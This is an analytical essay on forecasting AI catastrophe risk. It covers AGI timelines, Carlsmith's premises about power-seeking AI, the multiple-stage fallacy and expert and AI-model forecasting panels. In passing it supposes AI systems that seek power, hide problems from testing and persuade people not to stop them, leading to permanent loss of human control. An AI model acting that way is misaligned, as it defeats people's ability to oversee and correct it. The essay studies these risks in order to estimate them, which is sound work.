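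The blogger Scott Alexander published estimates for all three inputs in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the delay between AGI and a "point of no return", after which humans could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this delay is less than three years, 50% that it is less than ten and 75% that it is less than fifty. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity.

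Alexander expects a long delay after AGI, mainly because AI would need to be both superhuman and widely used. His median time from AGI to AI smarter than top human geniuses in most fields is four years, but he thinks about ten years would pass before AI did even half of knowledge work, partly because of regulation. He also describes a shortcut in which an AI not yet in use everywhere becomes extremely good at persuasion and talks people out of stopping it.

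If his probabilities are spread evenly between the dates he names, there is about a 20% chance that AI passes the point of no return by the middle of 2036. Multiplying this by the 20% chance that AI wants us gone when it becomes unstoppable gives a 4% chance of catastrophe within the ten years. So he can believe both figures and still think that this decade will probably be fine. The 4% assumes that the delay is independent of the arrival date, but AI improving itself could cause both an early arrival and a short delay. If the earliest arrivals always had the shortest delays, the chance of passing the point of no return by mid-2036 would rise to about 35%, and the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

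### Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive

In November 2026, the prominent forecast with the earliest dates came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This roughly means that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

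Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In that discussion, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding ways to do AI research more efficiently on a fixed stock of computer chips, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil thinks this has a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. An exponential arrival with a 14-year median gives AGI a 14% chance in the first three years, which happens to fall within Erdil's range for the singularity.

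In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. AGI meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers were using it. The definition included physical jobs, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

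These 59 people are not typical of AI researchers, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to become a leader in AI safety. In the survey of AI researchers in late 2023, half of the answers for the full automation of work ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That question set a higher bar, but the gap between the two groups is too large for the definition alone to explain.

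The latest of the four median dates comes from LEAP's April–May 2026 survey, which defines the arrival of AGI as the point when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

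The table applies the example's calculation to each forecast, with *q* still at 20% and the delay still averaging five years. None of these forecasters has endorsed those two numbers, so the last column is not anyone's own estimate.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Ten-year risk in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 15–17% |
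| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | About 13% |
| AI safety leaders | AI that could do over 90% of 2025 jobs, including physical ones | Median 2033 | 7.9% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 4.7% |
| LEAP experts | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 2.9% |

The LEAP row overstates the risk for two reasons. First, the 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts' unconditional probabilities are therefore 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their true median in the late 2050s. Second, the exponential curve puts more probability on the next few years than the experts do. It gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2036, while the experts give 20% by 2039. If that 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, the ten-year risk falls from 2.9% to 1.7%. If the yearly probability instead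 starts at zero and rises steadily, the risk is 1.0%.

A median alone isn't enough for this calculation, and forecasts of AGI can be very lopsided. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. For a ten-year window, the most useful thing to ask a forecaster is how likely AGI is to arrive in each of those ten years, because the calculation doesn't use their probabilities for later years.

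The first row also assumes no deliberate slowdown. Someone who accepts 16% on that assumption, but sees a one in four chance that governments will halt the most advanced AI work for the whole decade, should lower the estimate to 12%.

Recent experience gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. But forecasting 18 months ahead is easier than forecasting to 2040, and someone who underestimates progress in the short term may still overestimate it in the long term.

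### When the expected date moves

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed a lot in a short time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. One large reason was that the group had become less confident that AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

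Then METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated in November that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that much acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. A simple extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which assumes the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

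Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November 2025. In November 2026, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If, throughout this period, he had held the example's assumptions about what happens after AGI arrives, his estimate of the ten-year risk would have been about 9% in April 2025, 7% at the start of 2026 and 15–17% in November 2026. The estimate would have more than doubled in under a year without any change in his view of alignment.

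The METR report was about the speed of research, but a reader who sees only the totals might think they had learned something terrible about how AI systems behave. This is a good reason for forecasters to publish an arrival date for AGI next to any ten-year figure, so that readers can tell which belief has changed.

### Why the date and the risk are linked

So far we have assumed that *q* is the same whenever AGI arrives, but many people think early AGI would be more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Alexander estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years than with a mediocre team that had to rush.

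Replacing *q* with *q*(*a*), which depends on the arrival date *a*, would account for this. Suppose *q* is 30% if AGI arrives within five years and 10% if it arrives later, a gap of the size Alexander describes.

| Median arrival | Ten-year risk if *q* is always 20% | Ten-year risk if *q* is 30% early and 10% later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 12.6% | 17.1% |
| 7 years | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| 14 years | 4.7% | 5.7% |
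| 24 years | 2.9% | 3.5% |

All four ten-year figures go up, since AGI has to arrive fairly early to cause a catastrophe within ten years. The figures for the century mostly go down. With a 14-year median, the ten-year risk rises from 4.7% to 5.7%, while the risk by 2100 falls from 19% to 14%. Revising the date also has a larger effect than before. Bringing the median forward from 14 years to three now multiplies the ten-year risk by 3, compared with 2.7 when *q* was constant.

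A forecaster who ignores the link between arrival date and risk can underestimate the ten-year risk. With a 14-year median and this *q*(*a*), the average *q* over all arrival dates is about 14%. Putting that average into the original formula gives a ten-year risk of 3.4% instead of the correct 5.7%, because the average comes mostly from late arrivals, which are safer and fall outside the window.

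The safety leaders' survey shows a weak link of this kind between people. Respondents gave both a date for AGI and a probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median probability of 25%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only *r* = −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it shows that a straight-line relationship with the AGI date accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. People with the same AGI date still disagreed widely about the risk, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

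Earlier arrival also leaves more time for a catastrophe before 2100, but this can't explain much of the correlation. In the example, moving the median from 3 years to 14 lowers the risk by 2100 by less than one percentage point, and nobody in the survey gave a date after 2045. More likely, some beliefs affect both answers. Someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly will tend to expect AGI early and also doubt that people could keep it under control. But the survey compares different people, while *q*(*a*) describes how one person's estimate would change with the date. To measure that, the organisers would have to ask each respondent for the risk if AGI arrived in 2028 and the risk if it arrived in 2045.

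Early AGI could also be less risky than late AGI. It would probably be a descendant of today's language models, which Alexander finds "surprisingly friendly", whereas AGI in 2060 might work in some way that nobody has studied. Someone who found this convincing could give early AGI a lower *q*. Most of the safety leaders apparently don't find it convincing, or think the lost time matters more. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

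With the survey's 25%, a median arrival of seven years and an average delay of five years, the model gives a risk of about 10% over ten years. This is a rough upper estimate of the leaders' view of the risk from AI, because the question included extinction and disempowerment from any cause. It also depends on the assumed delay, which the survey didn't cover.

### Adding catastrophes that need no AGI

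The integral leaves out everything that AI could do before AGI exists. To include it, let *h*₀ be the yearly risk of an AI-caused catastrophe while there is no AGI, and *F*(*t*) the probability that AGI has arrived by time *t*. When *h*₀ is small, the full estimate is very nearly

P(catastrophe by *T*) ≈ ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*a*) · *q* · *G*(*T* − *a*) d*a* + *h*₀ ∫₀ᵀ [1 − *F*(*t*)] d*t*.

The second integral is the average number of years in the window without AGI. It covers disasters both before AGI arrives and in futures where it never does. Alexander, for example, thinks an engineered pandemic or nuclear war might happen on the way to superintelligence.

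LEAP's forecasts for slow AI progress suggest that *h*₀ is at most about 0.03% a year for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. At that rate, if the median arrival of AGI is three years away, the window contains an average of 3.9 years without AGI, and the extra term adds 0.12 percentage points to the 12.6% risk. If the median is 24 years away, the average is 8.7 years, and the term raises the risk from 2.9% to 3.2%.

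For people who think AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon, the extra term is most of the estimate. One commenter in an online debate about near-term AGI started with a 25% chance over the next hundred years, spread it evenly to get 2.5% a decade, and then divided by five to be cautious, which gave a 0.5% chance of AGI within ten years. With *q* at 20% and a five-year average delay, AGI then contributes about 0.06 percentage points and everything else contributes 0.3. Even if AGI were certain to end in catastrophe, the ten-year estimate would only rise from about 0.36% to 0.6%.

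## Estimating the risk after AGI step by step

The 20% chance that AGI eventually leads to catastrophe was only an example. For a better-founded number, a forecaster can list the steps that would have to occur between AGI and catastrophe, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

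### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would affect those plans. Such a system isn't necessarily AGI, because it could have all three properties and still be useless at much ordinary work.

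| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
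| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise gets only 40% because a system only has to be safe in the situations it will actually encounter, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the system was hiding them. The fourth gets more because it assumes the earlier premises, which already describe a world full of dangerous systems that are tempting to use. The fifth falls back to 40% because $1 trillion in damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and governments might well act in time after a disaster of that size.

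Without the first premise, the other five multiply to

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079,

or about 8%. That is Carlsmith's risk by 2070 if the technology arrives by then. It is a little lower than the eventual risk, *q*, because a system that arrived in 2065 would have only five years to do its worst.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. If he still put the chance of the technology arriving at 65%, his estimate of the risk given its arrival must have risen from 8% to over 15%. If he had raised the chance of arrival to 90%, that estimate need only have risen to about 11%. The note therefore doesn't show whether he had become more worried about AI or mainly expected it sooner.

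He asked readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small changes to several premises can change their product a lot. Raising the three middle premises from 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60% increases the total from 5% to 14%, and none of the new values looks extreme.

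### From 2070 to the next ten years

Replacing the 65% with the chance that the technology arrives by 2036 gives a ten-year estimate that is too high, because the 8% includes catastrophes in the 2040s, 2050s and 2060s. For example, someone who puts the chance of arrival by 2036 at 60% would get an overestimate of nearly 5% (0.60 × 0.079).

Every premise has to come true by the new date, so the forecaster has to reconsider all six probabilities. The second should probably go up, since companies already sell AI agents that plan and act. The third might also go up, because Carlsmith was counting on nearly 50 years of research into making AI safe. The fourth and fifth could move either way, because a shorter period leaves less time for AI to do damage and gain control, but also less time for governments to respond. If the six probabilities are 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 25% and 95%, which are invented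 for illustration, multiplying them gives a ten-year risk of 3.4%.

It may be easier to take the deadline out of the last five premises, multiply their probabilities to get *q*, and use the arrival-and-delay model for the timing. With *q* at 8%, a median arrival seven years away and an average delay of five years, that model gives a 3.1% chance of catastrophe by the deadline. The forecaster then has to think about dates only when estimating the arrival and the delay, instead of at every step.

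### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers, Trump would have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

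Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made this the main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*. A low figure in August may have been reasonable. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already won four stages would have no better than an even chance at the fifth. Yudkowsky argues that people may know each probability should assume the earlier steps happened, yet change their minds far less than they would if they saw those steps happen.

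He adds that forecasters overlook other ways to reach the same outcome. For example, Trump won so many delegates that the last stage in Silver's forecast, a fight at the party convention, never took place. And because people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Twenty stages at 90% each, for instance, give a combined probability of about 12%.

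A small example shows how much this can matter. A forecaster thinks it equally likely that today's methods of aligning AI work and that they don't. Takeover requires three steps. If the methods work, each step has a 10% chance, and if they don't, each has a 90% chance. Asked about any step by itself, she should answer 50%, and three of those multiply to 12.5%. But her real probability of takeover is

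0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.365.

If the first step happens, the methods have probably failed, so the second step is 82% likely, and if that happens too, the third is 89% likely. She should multiply these probabilities. Leaving out another route causes a smaller error here. If some other kind of takeover has a 5% chance whenever this one fails, including it raises her total from 36.5% to about 40%.

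Suppose that her colleague agrees about the first two steps but gives the third 22%, for a total of 9%. If they compared only their totals, they might argue about alignment, on which they agree. With the chain, they can see that they differ on the third step and ask why one of them expects people to regain control so late. Finding the source of a disagreement is the main reason to use a chain, and this reason still holds despite Yudkowsky's objection, as long as both forecasters update properly.

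Yudkowsky thinks people should give up the method altogether. The blogger jefftk defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. The post had estimated the chance that someone frozen after death will one day be revived. He replied that each probability had assumed success at the earlier steps, that no other route to revival seemed likely enough to matter, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He agreed that it is hard to update far enough on imagined events, but said such chains work fairly well for businesses predicting how many website visitors will buy something. This is weak support for using the method on AI takeover, because a business can count how many visitors leave at each stage and nobody has such counts for a takeover.

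Carlsmith's chain has had a better test of whether it exposes disagreements. In 2023, a group of superforecasters worked through the same premises.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
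| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. The two sides were still close after the fourth, when the superforecasters put the chance of reaching $1 trillion in damage at about 10% and Carlsmith put it at 14%. They disagreed about whether such damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control. They also disagreed about the last premise, but that is largely an ethical question about how bad a future run by AI would be. The overall estimates of 5% and 1% don't show where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

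The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. The fallacy would produce a gap like this, but a group's medians don't have to multiply to its overall estimate even when every forecaster is consistent.

The same method can be applied to the steps needed for survival. Nate Soares of MIRI, who put the risk by 2070 above 77%, objected that it is survival that requires many things to go right. Listing those things and giving each a moderate probability makes survival look unlikely, for the same reasons that Carlsmith's list might make catastrophe look unlikely. Carlsmith tried rewording his premises as a list of ways to avoid disaster and still got a risk of about 5%. He didn't think this removed much bias, though, because he was already used to his own numbers.

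### Uncertainty about each step

Forecasters usually give a single number for each step in a chain, however unsure they are. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that single numbers hide important information. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed AGI would arrive and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an overall risk of 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

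Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the headline estimate.

The results bunch near zero because a high answer can't offset a low one. If six steps are each equally likely to be 20% or 100%, the average for a step is 60%, and the average product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the median draw has three low values and three high ones, so its product is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The average is almost six times the median because a few draws have hardly any low values. One in 64 has none, which gives a product of 100%.

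Someone who has to decide now needs the mean. Imagine an official who is 90% sure that the risk from a new AI system is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. Her probability of disaster is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

or about 6%. The median is 1%, and it would stay at 1% if the worse possibility were certain death instead of a coin flip. If safeguards are worth buying whenever the risk is above 3%, she should buy them.

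The spread is still useful if she can wait. A cheap study that showed which case she was in would save her the cost of the safeguards nine times out of ten. Bates similarly recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and I think this part of the argument holds up well.

The 1.6% is harder to defend. It is the geometric mean of the odds from the simulations, not their ordinary mean or median. This method multiplies the odds from all n forecasts, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 50% it gives 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25.5%. Some forecasters like it for pooling different people's opinions about one event, but it isn't necessarily the right number for a decision. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations was about 9.6%, six times the 1.6% estimate.

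A second objection is that the simulations mix answers from different people. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% at all six steps and an optimist gives 20%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 53% and less than 0.01%, with a mean of about 27%. If the simulation instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. Most of the simulated forecasts then match neither person's views, because they combine, for example, the pessimist's answer on alignment with the optimist's answers on the steps that depend on it.

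When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% from simple multiplication. The geometric mean rose only to 2.3%. So the low headline figure comes mostly from the choice of average, and partly from mixing different respondents' answers. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize in a 2023 contest, but Schukraft explains in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

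### One route at a time

Carlsmith's premises are very broad because each covers many ways AI might seize power. A narrower question is easier to answer with evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers only the danger that large language models help cause an epidemic. Such an epidemic could happen without AGI, so part of the risk falls in the years before AGI arrives.

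The researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had gained several specified abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that models could already do it.

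The experts' estimate fell to 0.4% when they assumed both safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

| Assumption | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years, if the yearly risk stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| Language models have the stated abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| Safeguards and compulsory screening as well | 0.4% | 4% |

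The 14% is the chance of an epidemic that would kill about one eight-thousandth as many people as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Some of it is baseline risk that existed without the new abilities. The test also confirmed only one of the abilities the experts had been told to assume, so the full 1.5% may not apply yet. Still, a health minister could do far more with this table than with a p(doom), because it lists two measures and their estimated combined effect.

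Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this approach into a general procedure. Their organisation, SaferAI, has mainly tried it on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. choose a set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack;
2. break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every stage, and the damage from a success;
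3. estimate all of these without AI;
4. choose measurements of AI ability, such as scores on standard tests, that bear on them;
5. ask experts how each estimate would change if AI could do the harder tasks on those tests;
6. combine the answers in a simulation that keeps track of the experts' uncertainty.

To see how the parts fit together, imagine 20 criminal gangs that each attack five companies a year. A gang can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or through a flaw in the software, which works 12.5% of the time. If the two are independent and the gang tries both, it gets in with probability

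1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.30.

Suppose a ransomware attack has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 20% chance of spreading through it, and then a 50% chance of locking the company's files. An attempt therefore succeeds 3% of the time. A hundred attempts a year would lead to three successes on average, and at $2 million each, they would cause $6 million in damage. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of getting in to 45%, there would be nine successes and $18 million in damage. A test of only how good AI is at breaking in would miss most of this increase, because it wouldn't measure the rise in attempts.

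Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether experts review such numbers properly. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of past attacks to learn from. Loss of control has no past cases, and step 3 makes little sense for it because the danger does not exist without AI.

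### Adding the routes together

The total risk from AI depends on how the separate routes to catastrophe are related, as with the Delphi study's 24 risks. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If all five would happen in the same futures, where AI advances fast and governments do nothing, the chance could be as low as 4%. If no two can happen in the same future, it is 20%.

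Murray and colleagues assume that alternative paths are independent, mostly for simplicity. They also mention that more people will probably attempt attacks when attacks become more likely to succeed, a link that their model leaves out.

Errors in the separate estimates also accumulate. TFD, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people overestimate the risk from each of many routes to catastrophe and so get too high a total. If ten independent routes each carry a 1% risk, the total is just under 10%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, perhaps because 1% feels dismissive, gets a total of about 40%. TFD notes that people seldom do this calculation openly. They are more likely to say that things can go wrong in many ways and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

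Other omissions lower the total. Murray and colleagues chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before, a choice they defend for forecasts covering the next 12 months. Over ten years, AI could enable many attacks that nobody has tried. Their formulas can include a term for unmodelled paths, but they set it to zero. They also warn that the method probably underestimates risk when a few rare events cause most of the damage, as they would in any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

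Estimating the risk of each route separately would miss some catastrophes. If an engineered epidemic killed 500 million people and the collapse of power grids killed another 400 million, the two together would pass the threshold of a tenth of humanity, though neither would alone. Separate teams studying epidemics and power grids could each correctly report that the danger it studied would fall short of the threshold.

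A forecaster can add a separate estimate for scenarios that the steps don't cover. Carlsmith suggested raising his 5% by a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit his premises, though he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

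## How estimates are collected from people and AI models

Carlsmith made his estimate alone and published his reasoning for each step. Most of the other figures discussed so far come from groups, so they also depend on who took part, how the organisers worded the question and what reward they offered for good answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried three different methods: a tournament in 2022; the LEAP panel, which began in 2025; and AIRO, which has put its questions to AI models since September 2026. The table also includes the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose figures people quote more often than most.

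| Project | Who answers | How they answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 tournament | 80 superforecasters and 89 experts | Alone, then in teams, over several months | Prizes for persuasive reasons and for predicting other forecasters' answers |
| 2023 researcher survey | 2,778 authors of AI papers | One questionnaire | $50 for taking part |
| LEAP | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public | A new survey roughly every month | Scores for accuracy |
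| AIRO | Four AI models | Web research, repeated weekly | None |

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 59 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, first alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

By the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The AI experts' figure for 2100 was 12%. If the superforecasters' yearly risk was constant from 2031 to 2050, their forecasts imply a chance of about 0.2% by September 2036, nearly all of it after 2030.

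After months of discussion, the two groups' estimates still differed by more than a factor of five. One superforecaster, who thought the others underrated AI, guessed that about half of the gap came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become this century. This participant would have preferred to debate when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would improve, instead of covering so many questions. Other participants remembered careless forecasts, including some that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, though a few such answers need not change a median much.

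The organisers may also have accidentally influenced the answers. Their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that many others had treated the highest well-known estimates, of about 10%, as a ceiling. The AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 is close to the figures on the list. But the superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%, so the list can't have strongly influenced everyone.

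The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a global catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

### LEAP and the question about its own panel

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, and nobody has updated them since. The institute plans to run LEAP for three years and repeat many of its questions to track how opinions change. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population. Panelists also explain their forecasts, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three surveys.

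The mix of professions seems to matter little. The institute compared the four kinds of expert on questions about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Economists disagree widely with one another, as do AI company staff, but the two groups' medians are similar. These comparisons come from the first three surveys, so they don't show whether the professions also agree about catastrophe.

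Anyone will be able to look up the answers to most LEAP questions, such as how much US electricity AI uses in 2030. The overall speed of AI progress is an exception, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it was rapid. So respondents to the first survey read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute at first mistakenly reported the resulting figures, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, as the chances of those scenarios.

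The difference between a predicted share and a chance is easy to miss. Imagine a panelist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. On average, then, she expects a share of

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26,

or 26%. This is her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. But 10% is the share she thinks most likely, and she might write that instead. If she misreads the question as asking for a probability, she will write 20%. Three panelists with identical beliefs could therefore give three different answers, and a superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having misread the question in this way.

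The institute's corrected wording describes the question accurately, but it can't repair the answers, because nobody knows how many panelists misread it.

The institute's researchers still defended the format. They can score a forecast of the panel's vote, but not a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. They also think it is useful to know what a stubborn panelist expects everyone else to conclude. Critics suggested also asking for the plain probability, which seems right because most readers want that number. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion because forecasters can give a probability that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

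The reader who spotted the error also complained that none of the scenarios described AI stalling, which the correction doesn't address. Even in the slow scenario, AI could complete about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" too, and the scenarios may have suggested to panelists that they should expect at least this much progress. The institute replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

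### AIRO's four models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects estimates from AI models instead of human panelists, who can get confused or tired. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with only one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

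The main reason to trust AI models' forecasts is their record on other questions. In July 2026, an AI model matched the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's standard forecasting test. Models can also work through many outcomes, dates and thresholds without the boredom that evidently affected the tournament's participants. Weekly forecasts can reflect a new model or law long before the next survey of experts.

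The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the ForecastBench result gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available, and it calls AIRO a supplement to asking people. It also warns that some of AIRO's figures, such as those for epidemics and cyberattacks, cover more than deaths. Economic damage of $220 billion, for example, counts the same as 100,000 deaths.

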